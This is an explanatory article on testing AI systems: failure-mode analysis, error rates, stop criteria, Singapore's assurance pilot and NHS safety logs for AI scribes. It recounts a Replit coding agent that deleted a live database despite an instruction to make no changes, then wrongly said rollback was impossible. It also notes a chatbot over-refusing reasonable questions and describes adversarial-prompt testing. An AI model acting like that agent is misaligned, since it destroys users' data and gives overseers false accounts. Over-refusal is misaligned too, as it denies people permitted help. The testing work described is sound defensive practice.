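# Testing AI systems for failure modes, documenting their limitations and deciding when to stop deployment

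## Failure modes, error rates, known limitations and stop criteria

Testing an AI system for failure modes means looking for specific ways it can go wrong, such as leaving out an exception to a rule, and measuring how often each happens. The organisation then records the conditions under which the system fails or has not been tested, and decides what evidence would make it stop deployment. That decision may be made by the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which uses it and often cannot inspect the model it has bought. In either organisation, an assurance team tests the system and reports whether the evidence supports using it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from auditing in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. An audit mostly judges a system's results after deployment, while assurance also examines how people built the system and continues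 throughout its life.

Most of the methods used to test and document AI systems are older than the systems themselves. The US military set out failure mode and effects analysis in a 1949 procedure, and Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Software testing contributed version numbering, rerunning tests after every change and the go/no-go decision before a release. Machine-learning researchers later added standard documents such as the model card, a short account of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where its limits lie. Engineers' main contribution is probably strictness about unqualified claims such as "our assistant is 90% accurate". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a statement about reliability has meaning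 only alongside a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence that still fits those conditions.

In a hypothetical example, a company with 20,000 staff wants an assistant that answers questions about company policy, such as how much notice an employee must give before parental leave, who may approve a flight, and which machines require a second person present. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. The company expects about 5,000 questions a week.

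### Listing the ways to fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of the system's parts. For each part the team writes down every way it can fail, what would cause that, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. The policy assistant has a document store, a search function, a language model, a screen and, at the end of the line, an employee who acts on the answer. The store may hold an old policy, the search may miss the relevant paragraph, and the model may produce a hallucination (output that the source material does not support) or an omission (relevant source material that the output leaves out). The screen may hide the link to the source, and the employee may never click on it. One completed row looks like this:

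| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Document store and search |
| Failure mode | Search returns a superseded parental leave policy |
| Cause | Human resources (HR) uploads the new version and leaves the old one in the store |
| Effect | An employee gives eight weeks' notice where the rule is now twelve, and loses the planned dates |
| Means of detection | Nightly comparison of the store with HR's register of policies in force |
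| Scores from 1 to 10 | Severity 6, occurrence 5, detection 4 (10 means hardest to detect) |

The cause and detection columns matter because one failure mode can have several causes that need different checks. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists out-of-date information as a failure mode and gives two examples. ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope after his death, although the page it cited had the right name. Copilot said NATO had 30 members instead of 32, accurately citing a 2023 article that had since become outdated. Checking each answer against its source would catch the error about the Pope but miss the one about NATO. Catching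 the NATO error, like catching the old leave policy, requires checking the age of the source.

FMEA starts from individual parts, and CSIRO's guide warns that it can miss failures that are visible only in the system as a whole. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, a model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it. Each part seems to have worked on its own. Treating the employee as a component, as the policy team did, helps somewhat in catching such failures.

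Teams commonly multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number" and address the failures with the highest numbers first. Suppose the policy assistant may leave out the rule that a second person must stand by while someone services a machine with its guard off. The team scores this failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which gives 60. The assistant may also cite the wrong paragraph number under a correct answer, which the team scores 3, 4 and 5, also giving 60. A failure that could kill someone therefore gets the same priority as a nuisance.

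The scores for severity, occurrence and detection are rankings. A severity of 10 is not measurably twice a severity of 5, so the product of the three scores is not a meaningful measure. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, counts 1,000 possible combinations of scores that give only 120 different products. In one of Wheeler's examples from the car industry, a hazardous fault that occurs without warning and a flaw in fit and finish both score 360. Wheeler proposes sorting by severity first, then by occurrence, then by detection. A reader of the column objected that strict sorting also misleads, because it ranks a severe failure that almost never happens above a slightly less severe one that happens daily. The objection is fair, but sorting at least keeps the three scores visible, so people can dispute them.

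The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) still has teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band therefore scores 5, the same as an almost certain but trivial event. The lowest band covers every probability under 5%, so a chance of one in 25 and a chance of one in a million get the same likelihood score. Teams are then meant to compare the result with their organisation's risk appetite, the level of risk it has agreed to accept, so any flaw in the score carries over into that comparison.

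### What counts as an error, and per what

An error rate is the share of checked outputs that reviewers judge wrong under a stated definition of wrong. To measure one, the company's HR specialists take 200 questions from last year's help-desk records and agree on a correct reference answer for each. They run the questions through the assistant and mark the results. Fourteen answers contradict the policy in force, and another 6 leave out an exception that applied to the person asking. In 16 more, the assistant reports that it cannot find an answer, although the policy has one. Another 10 answers are correct but cite the wrong paragraph.

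The error rate is therefore 7%, 10%, 18% or 23%, depending on which faults the company counts as errors. The news study shows the same kind of spread for a single set of real responses. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports that about 20% had major accuracy errors. The EBU and BBC's headline figure was 45%, the share with at least one significant issue of any type, meaning something that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing problems alone affected 31%. Including minor faults raises the figure to 81%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

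Refusals to answer are difficult to score. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which excludes "I don't know", and finds that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination use that definition. If the policy team counts non-answers as errors, it penalises the assistant for caution, but if it ignores them, an assistant that declines every hard question looks excellent. The company avoids both problems by reporting non-answers separately from errors. For errors, it settles on the 10% definition (a contradiction or a missing exception) because those are the answers that would mislead an employee.

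The unit counted changes the error rate as much as the definition of an error does. The 200 answers contain about 1,000 sentences, of which 16 are false, so the rate per sentence is about 1.6%. This rate excludes omissions, such as an exception the assistant left out, because there is no sentence to mark as false. The questions came from 80 help-desk cases, and 16 of those cases (20%) contain at least one wrong answer. Sixty answers led someone to file a form or make a booking, and 3 of those actions (5%) were wrong.

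Published error rates also depend on what is counted. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of made-up content in multi-turn conversations, counts individual claims in some fields, but for code it flags the whole response if any part is wrong. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of answers and 40.8% of conversations in a single set of two-question exchanges from 2023. The marking was also uncertain, as three trained annotators reached an agreement score of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A team that replaces its reviewers with an automated grader (a language model that marks the outputs) has to check the grader against people for the same reason.

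### Errors that accumulate

The company is also considering a later version that would complete a leave application by itself: read the policy, check the calendar, fill in the form, notify the manager, and so on through 50 steps. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, then each goes right with probability 1 − *e*, all *k* steps go right with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one error is

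1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*.

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that at this rate the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps.

They rightly present the formula only as a baseline, because real steps are seldom independent. In the conversations that Ren and colleagues marked, the formula predicts an error in 53% of two-answer exchanges. The observed rate was lower, at 40.8%, because wrong answers tended to fall in the same conversations. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *APIFlow-Bench*, which tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks individually, so it would complete about 35% of 20-task chains if the tasks were independent. It completed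 72.7%. The difference arises partly because the marking did not recheck every intermediate step of a chain, and partly because a model that can handle the early tasks in a given setting tends to handle the later ones too.

Dependence can also make failure more likely, since an early mistake may cause later ones, while recovery makes it less likely. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, a run picks up an error at 3% of steps, and each step with an uncorrected error carries a 5% chance of irreversible failure. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the system has a 25% chance at each step of finding and correcting an existing error, about six in ten survive. For the leave application, the company should therefore measure failures over complete applications and keep the formula as a warning that a small error rate per step can still lead to many failed applications.

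### What one sample can establish

Twenty wrong answers in 200 give an observed error rate of 10%, but another 200 questions would have given a somewhat different count. A confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range of true error rates compatible with the sample. The 95% interval, calculated by Wilson's method, a standard one, runs from about 6.6% to 14.9%. The 95% means that if the company drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

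The calculation assumes 200 independent questions, but they came in clusters from 80 cases, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. Repeated runs of the same question are not independent either. Wan and colleagues ran every task five times and calculated that treating the runs as independent would have understated their intervals by roughly half. Repetition is still useful because it reveals inconsistency, which matters to an employee who asks only once. Each of their 19 models passed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share passed on all five ranged from 42% to 86%.

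Before the test, the company had written down an evidence threshold, the amount and strength of evidence that a decision requires. It would launch only if the upper end of the 95% interval was below 5%. The assistant fails by a wide margin. The team removes old documents from the store, changes the instructions about exceptions, and tests again with 400 new questions, each from a different case. Reusing the first 200 would have made the system look more accurate than it was, since the team had just used them to fix it. This time 10 answers are wrong, an observed error rate of 2.5% with an interval from 1.4% to 4.5%, so the company launches.

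The assistant launches with a record of its known limitations, which are the conditions under which testers know that it fails or have not tried it. It does badly when a question needs two policies at once, and nobody has tested it on questions from the Irish office, where leave law differs. Meeting the accepted rate of 2.5% does not make the assistant safe, because at 5,000 questions a week it would still give 125 misleading answers.

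### Writing the rule for stopping

A stop criterion is a rule, written before anyone sees the results, that specifies what evidence leads to a pause, a rollback or a withdrawal. It is written first because people who have spent a year on a system can excuse almost any result once they have seen it. A usable rule has seven parts, and if one is missing, people will argue about that part instead.

| Part | The policy assistant's rule |
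|---|---|
| Measure | Share of answers that contradict the policy in force or leave out an exception that applies |
| Population | All live answers from the past week |
| Sample | 200 answers chosen at random; two HR specialists mark each one |
| Threshold | 12 or more wrong |
| Action | Switch the assistant off and show staff the ordinary policy search page |
| Decision-maker | Head of HR operations, or a named deputy |
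| Deadline | Four hours after the specialists finish the count |

Expert review of a small sample of live outputs is a spot check, which British departments call dip sampling. The company can calculate in advance how often this check will raise an alarm. If the true error rate stays at its launch level of 2.5%, chance alone will produce the 12 or more wrong answers that trigger an alarm in about one week in 200, so false alarms will be rare. If the rate rises to 10%, the check will detect the increase in 98 weeks out of 100. If the rate doubles to 5%, the check will detect it in only three weeks out of ten. The company can accept that delay, pay for a larger sample, or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

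A weekly rate is also unsuitable for detecting answers that omit the machine-guard rule. If that failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it, and detecting rare failures generally requires far larger samples. The company therefore adds a second rule that it will switch off all answers about machinery after one confirmed case from any source, including a complaint.

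"Stopping" covers several actions. The company has already used one, refusing to launch, which is the least disruptive because no employee has yet relied on the system. In the ninth week after launch, HR uploads thirty revised policies and leaves the old versions in the store, as described in the FMEA row. The nightly comparison should have caught this, but someone had turned it off during maintenance. In the next spot check, 17 of 200 answers are wrong, and the head of HR operations orders a pause. The team switches the assistant off while it looks for the cause, and the company expects to turn it back on.

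A rollback, which replaces the deployed version with the earlier one, would have been the right response to a faulty model update, but it would do nothing here because the model has not changed and the fault is in the documents. Rollback also leaves past effects in place, so the company still has to find the employees who gave eight weeks' notice on the assistant's advice and tell them it was wrong. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of systems built from several AI agents, and its annotations rated restoring the agent's own earlier state as sufficient in only 35 of them.

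After two days the team applies a restriction. The assistant again answers questions about travel and expenses, while questions about leave go to a person until HR has cleaned the document store. If the same failure had kept returning, or if checking had come to cost more than the help desk the assistant was meant to relieve, the company could have chosen withdrawal and ended the service permanently. Pan and colleagues recommend matching the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging, through a pause or required human confirmation, to isolating the system. They add that test evidence expires when the model, the documents or the tools change. By that principle, the team should have retested the assistant when the thirty policies were uploaded, a week before the spot check found the damage.

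### What government guidance asks for

Current British guidance contains most of these elements. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework from the UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, asks teams to set a maximum acceptable error rate at the planning stage, before a model exists. Testing ends in a recommendation to proceed, proceed with conditions or rework, and a senior responsible owner or governance board then makes the go/no-go decision. Teams document the known limitations of their data, retest whenever the model or its data change, and match the depth of testing to the possible harm. The framework is voluntary, and departments may adapt it. The UK government adds in its risk toolkit that teams often overlook the value of planning how to respond if a risk materialises. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and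 Technology has published a draft evaluation method that runs from stating objectives to questioning the resulting evidence (Pan et al.).

Boban also asks for an emergency stop and a record of the mean time to shutdown, which is how long the system takes on average to go fully out of service after someone starts to switch it off. The policy assistant handles about 125 questions in a working hour. At the ninth week's error rate of 8.5%, about eleven more employees get a wrong answer for every working hour between the count and the actual switch-off.

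## Singapore's pilot: testing 17 AI applications already in use

In March and April 2025, outside testers examined 17 AI applications already in use as part of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. The government had launched the pilot that February with a press release from its digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised the pilot and paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. They hoped to turn working practice into shared norms and encourage a market for independent testing.

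About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. They covered ten industries, among them banking, health care and software. Sixteen of the applications were live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served staff and five served the public. A person worked alongside the system in twelve cases.

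The pilot's rules required testers to examine the whole application, because the same model can be adequate in one setting and dangerous in another, and because the documents, filters and other components around it can cause failures of their own. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, Resaro, one of the testing firms, found that a single model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on how the deployer structured the prompt and what context it supplied. A deployer therefore cannot rely on the model developer's test results alone.

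### Four choices in designing a test

The pilot's main report, the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, divides test design into four choices: which risks to test, which metrics to use, which data to test with, and who or what evaluates the output.

Some deployers chose which risks to test by starting with a long list from regulations and cutting it down. Others asked what would most hurt their users or their own organisation. Fourtitude, which sells a customer service chatbot to Malaysian utilities and public agencies, worried that a model trained abroad would offend local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. It also listed accuracy and ease of use as priorities, but the pilot tested neither, so a good result would not have shown whether the chatbot gives customers the right information about their bills.

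MIND Interview, whose software screens job candidates, chose impact ratios by sex and race as its metrics. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Metrics for free text are harder to interpret. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports a statement or merely that the source does not contradict it. An invented detail on a subject the source never mentions would pass only under the second definition.

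**Test data.** Thirteen of the 17 deployers had trouble finding suitable data. Public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test questions, can cover toxic language but not the contents of a company's internal documents. Fourtitude wrote 68 prompts, and its tester, AIDX, applied ten attack methods to each to produce 680 adversarial cases, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025). Resaro had no client data for FinMate, an assistant for investigators of suspected money laundering. It built 400 artificial cases instead, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025): 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors such as typos and negative ages.

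Language models marked outputs in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the main report's text and table differ by one), and people did so in about as many. The volume of replies from Changi Airport's chatbot shows why testers used automated graders. PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 adversarial prompts, and a grader scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic, and its grader split every answer into separate claims and looked for each one in the airport's documents. Guardrails AI adjusted its graders three or four times before they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025).

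### A hospital summary with the right advice and the wrong facts

Changi General Hospital's application reads colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on any tissue removed. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and uses US guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital had been checking the application's summaries with an off-the-shelf quality score. Such a score may give every fact equal weight, although a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

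The hospital's tester, SoftServe, used about 100 anonymised past reports for which experts had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. It ran four checks, set out in the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025):

- Do the eight extracted facts match the experts' facts?
- Does the recommendation match the experts' recommendation?
- Are the extracted facts consistent with one another? If the application finds no adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous), it should not record a size for the largest one.
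- Does the recommendation follow from the extracted facts? To answer this, SoftServe rewrote the guidelines as ordinary code.

Sometimes the recommendation was right although the facts were wrong, which can happen because several findings lead to the same advice. The US guidelines recommend another colonoscopy in three years for an adenoma of 10 mm or more, and also for an adenoma of any size with a villous (finger-like) structure. If the application misreads a 12 mm villous adenoma as 2 mm, it still recommends three years, so checking only the recommendation would miss the error. If it makes the same mistake with a single 12 mm adenoma that is not villous, it will recommend seven to ten years instead of three.

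The tests had faults. SoftServe's code lacked rules for some unusual cases, so a mismatch could be caused by an error in that code. SoftServe had also planned to check the experts' reference answers for internal contradictions, but did not during the pilot. The hospital and SoftServe concluded that 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones. The work took about 30 hours, and the hospital and SoftServe kept the error rates confidential.

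### A chatbot tested only from outside

A multinational insurer offers the public a chatbot that gives road safety advice based on a document of about 200 pages. Verify AI, which tested the chatbot, could see only its final replies. The tester used a language model to write questions from passages in the document, so it knew what each answer should contain and which passage the answer should cite. The test included 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 that went beyond the document and 50,000 adversarial ones, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025).

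Verify AI found frequent hallucinations, but it struggled to confirm them or trace their causes because it could not see which passages the chatbot's search had fetched. Many of the errors in its accuracy scores were refusals, because the chatbot often declined reasonable questions about safe driving. An insurer would loosen its filters to fix these refusals, but would improve the search or the model's instructions to fix false advice.

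Neither case study includes an error rate, so they don't show which application was more reliable. They do show that access to intermediate facts helps testers find where an application failed. SoftServe had this access and could identify the step that failed with about 100 reports, while Verify AI lacked it and often couldn't identify the step even with 160,000 questions.

### Testing inside the application

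In an application that uses retrieval-augmented generation, testers can examine what the search returned, whether the answer reflects it, and whether the answer is correct. For the policy assistant, the combinations would point to different faults:

| Search returned | Answer reflects that text | Final answer | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | No | Wrong | The model misread the policy or added to it |
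| Superseded policy | Yes | Wrong | The document store or the search |
| Irrelevant policy | No | Correct | The search; the model guessed or relied on its training |

An end-to-end test would mark the last case as a success, but the assistant would probably start giving wrong answers as soon as the company changed its rules.

QuantPi tested these stages separately for Unique, whose assistant helps bank staff research investments. For each query, the search returned ten passages. QuantPi checked whether a relevant passage was among them and how high it ranked, scoring 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, then averaging over all queries. It also measured the share of claims in the final answers that the retrieved text supported. The AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Research Assistant* (2025) acknowledges that the test used only 200 samples and that, without a comparable system,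 the two firms could not tell whether a score of 0.4 was good or bad.

Another way to locate a fault is to change one part and repeat the test. For a wealth manager's research assistant, LatticeFlow AI designed a test that asks the system the same questions twice, once with a small set of relevant documents and once with the full store. If the answers are worse with the full store, the search is probably at fault. AIDX ran identical attacks on Fourtitude's chatbot and on the model underneath it, which separates the effect of the chatbot's safeguards from that of the model.

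This kind of testing takes more work, and the deployer has to prepare for it. Four of the 17 cases lacked detailed records of what happened between input and output. A deployer that buys a finished product may need to secure access to those records in the contract.

### How much the pilot can establish

The pilot is good evidence about how to test AI applications, but not about how well these ones worked. IMDA and the foundation chose not to seek access to the results, which the deployers could keep private. AIDX's published chart for Fourtitude contains "disguised" results. The participants were also volunteers, and a company that expects an embarrassing result is less likely to invite an outside tester. Much of the published advice came from the testing firms, which have an interest in selling more tests.

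Testers also had little time. Most ran a few hundred cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total. The pilot's rule was to test whole applications, but restrictions on data sometimes undermined that design. The AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025) explains that the wealth manager withheld its prompts and documents for privacy reasons, so LatticeFlow AI used its own data and concentrated on the underlying model.

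The problem was worse at the drug company MSD, whose tool drafts reports on clinical trials. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Clinical Study Report Authoring* (2025), Resaro tested a single generated report and, because it could not obtain the original inputs, reconstructed them from that report. This method can catch a paragraph that contradicts a table in the same report. But if the tool had left out a serious side effect, the reconstructed inputs would have lacked it too, and the test would have missed the omission.

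The main report also gives no example of a deployer pausing or withdrawing an application because of its test results. Perhaps none needed to, but outsiders cannot tell because the results are confidential.

### The Starter Kit and its missing pass marks

IMDA drew on the pilot for its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines published in January 2026. The kit covers five risks and recommends testing both the final output and the components behind it. In the table below, the system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions to the model, and filters screen inputs or outputs.

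| Risk | Tests of the final output | Components to test | Public test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Accuracy within the application's subject; suitable replies to questions outside it | Retrieval | Sets on Singapore and Southeast Asia, in development |
| Bias in decisions | Compare outcomes between groups; change one attribute, such as sex, and see whether the decision changes | Model, system prompt, input filters | None, because fairness depends on the use |
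| Undesirable content | What kinds appear, how often and how easily; whether the application refuses too much | Filters, system prompt | One for Western settings; regional sets in development |
| Data leakage | What kinds of data leak, how often and how easily; whether the application refuses too much | Filters, system prompt | None, because each application holds different data |
| Adversarial prompts | Resistance to attacks that a user types and to attacks hidden in material the application reads | Filters, system prompt | Several, mostly useful as models for the deployer's own tests |

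The kit has no universal pass marks. IMDA lets each organisation set its own, reasoning that a medical diagnosis tool needs greater accuracy than a general enquiry service. The kit does have organisations choose their pass marks before testing, as the policy company did, but a deployer can still choose a lenient one and may have little to compare it with. At Changi Airport, the testers found no accepted standard for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot and relied on the airport's own expectations.

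IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Even if an application passes all 50 prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. If it passes all 200, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The guidance underestimates how many prompts it takes to catch rare failures. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote in the pilot's main report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, and IMDA repeats the figure. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 of them have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000.

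### Applications that take actions

Three of the pilot's applications were agents, in which a language model chose the steps of a task and the tools for each. The volunteer-run service in the AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker* (2025) can search online, open web pages and scan links for malicious content. Advai tested the service and used its knowledge of the hand-offs between steps to refine its attacks. Resaro wrote 300 queries for FinMate's chatbot that covered every tool it could call, along with attempts at misuse such as requests for forbidden data. Of the 13 follow-up cases from 2026 in the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium*, only two have agents in their titles, one for hiring and one for financial reporting.

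An agent's final message is weak evidence of what it did. For example, the leave agent planned by the policy company could report the correct dates after sending the form to the wrong manager. Testers therefore have to check whether, for each action, the agent chose the right tool, gave it the right inputs, had permission to use it and left the records in the right state. Even if errors are rare at each step, they add up over a long task. IMDA notes in the Starter Kit that an output filter can check an agent's tool calls before the system carries them out.

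Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA also published in January 2026, recommends that deployers limit the tools and data an agent can access and consider whether its actions can be undone. It also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. The leave agent could draft a form without approval, since an employee can discard the draft, but it should get approval before emailing the manager, because the email can't be taken back once the manager has read it.

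An incident in July 2025 shows why written instructions do not provide this protection. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent then produced a message ruling out a rollback, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

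Lemkin's instruction was text for the model to interpret, and no control outside the model blocked the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separation protects the live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. A deployer can test that protection by telling the agent to delete records in a copy of the system and confirming that the database blocks the deletion. The deployer should also practise restoring the data, since the agent may be wrong about whether a deletion can be undone.

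## AI-written clinical notes: recording hazards and weighing errors by harm

AI scribes record a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model summarizes it under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician then corrects the draft and approves it for the patient's record. Some products also draft letters or suggest the codes that hospitals use to classify diagnoses.

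AI-written notes give clinicians more time and attention for the patient. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a Dutch-speaking clinic say eye contact improved immediately because the keyboard was out of the way. In their first evaluation, documentation time per outpatient visit fell by about 30%. The UK government says a trial in the National Health Service (NHS) shortened appointments and allowed emergency departments to see more patients.

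Errors can enter at each stage. The Dutch clinic's speech recognition turned *pantoprazole*, a drug for stomach acid, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). Interpreters can also introduce errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated consultations in which interpreters made 20 errors, 11 of which appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 in another's. The language model can then distort an accurate transcript. After a patient at the Dutch clinic talked about past cancer treatment, the cardiology note included advice to continue chemotherapy.

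The last stage is the clinician's check, which fails if the clinician trusts the draft too readily. It is also less likely to catch omissions, because the clinician has to remember what is missing.

### The hazard log and the safety case

England has two mandatory safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the developer and DCB0160 to the organisation that adopts the product. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that both organisations must assess the risks. Each appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee the work. The officer's main documents are a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient and what the organisation is doing about each, and a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough for a stated use.

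The adopting hospital needs its own safety documents as well as the supplier's, because some hazards depend on local accents, record systems and working habits. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version (29 July 2026), tells adopters to obtain the supplier's safety case and write their own. They should also collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Pilots may last up to four months and are not exempt from these requirements.

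A hazard log resembles failure mode and effects analysis, but it starts from harm to a patient and works back to the causes. A hospital might write this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note records "no known drug allergies" for a patient who reported a penicillin allergy |
| Causes | Speech recognition misses a word, or the language model reverses the patient's statement |
| Harm | Another doctor relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction |
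| Severity | Death or permanent injury of one patient, the second-highest of five levels |
| Likelihood before controls | Low: it could happen, but on the great majority of occasions it will not |
| Controls | The scribe cannot change the allergy field in the patient's record; the clinician confirms allergies separately before signing; the prescribing system checks the allergy field |
| Remaining risk | Same severity, very low likelihood; the clinical safety officer accepts it for outpatient clinics and reviews it monthly |

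The controls make the reaction less likely but no less severe. The prescribing system's check works even if the clinician is tired, but only for allergies already in the record. If the patient first mentions the allergy in this consultation, the clinician is the only safeguard.

The severity and likelihood levels follow *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which adapts them from medical device practice. Its "very low" likelihood covers errors in fewer than 1% of notes. A hospital that produces 2,000 notes a month could have nearly 20 false allergy statements a month and still give this hazard the lowest likelihood rating. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the hospital would need to check about 300 notes and find no false allergy statements.

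These documents now matter more for the simplest scribes. On the day version 3 appeared, NHS England and the medical devices regulator, the MHRA, wrote to NHS leaders that some products that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician's review are not medical devices. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), leaves hospitals responsible for safe deployment whether or not a product is a medical device. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, notes that the two DCB standards also apply in both cases. It cites an MHRA example in which an option to generate suggested diagnoses makes a scribe a medical device, even if its label describes it as administrative.

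Compliance with the standards is low, and EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* describes a 2026 study of why. The researchers left out primary care, so compliance among GPs is unknown. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its example hazard logs for scribes were still in development when version 3 came out.

### Marking notes sentence by sentence

A hazard log needs evidence of how often each error occurs. Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for the scribe company Tortus AI, ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly mock GP appointments. In nearly all the experiments, GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote the notes from transcripts.

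Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript. They marked hallucinated sentences in the note and clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
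| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so the last row, calculated from the study's counts, gives a better comparison. A single hallucination is more likely to be major than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues emphasise, but omissions were so much more common that they made up more than three-quarters of all major errors. A supplier that worked only on hallucinations would therefore leave most major errors unaddressed.

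Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and negations, which reverse a clinically relevant fact, made up 30%. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying type because a later reader who finds two contradictory statements may not be able to tell which is true.

Changes to the prompt moved these numbers a great deal. Each count below covers 25 notes.

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
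|---|---|---|---|
| Revised template and style rules (experiment 3 to 8) | Major: 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Extract a list of facts first, then write the note (3 to 5) | Major: 4 to 25; minor: 5 to 29 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
| Writing rules and fixed headings for structured output (6 to 11) | All: 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

The prompt in experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death". Experiment 8 dropped the warning and added concrete instructions, such as to include all important negative findings and to preserve quantities. Extracting the facts first made the notes so much worse that the team abandoned the step, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution. A change that looks like an improvement is therefore still a reason to retest.

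The size of the improvements is less certain. Several instructions changed between experiments 3 and 8, so it's unclear from the results which of them helped. The team also compared prompts on the same consultations it used to refine them, which tends to make the final version look better than it is. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% of notes.

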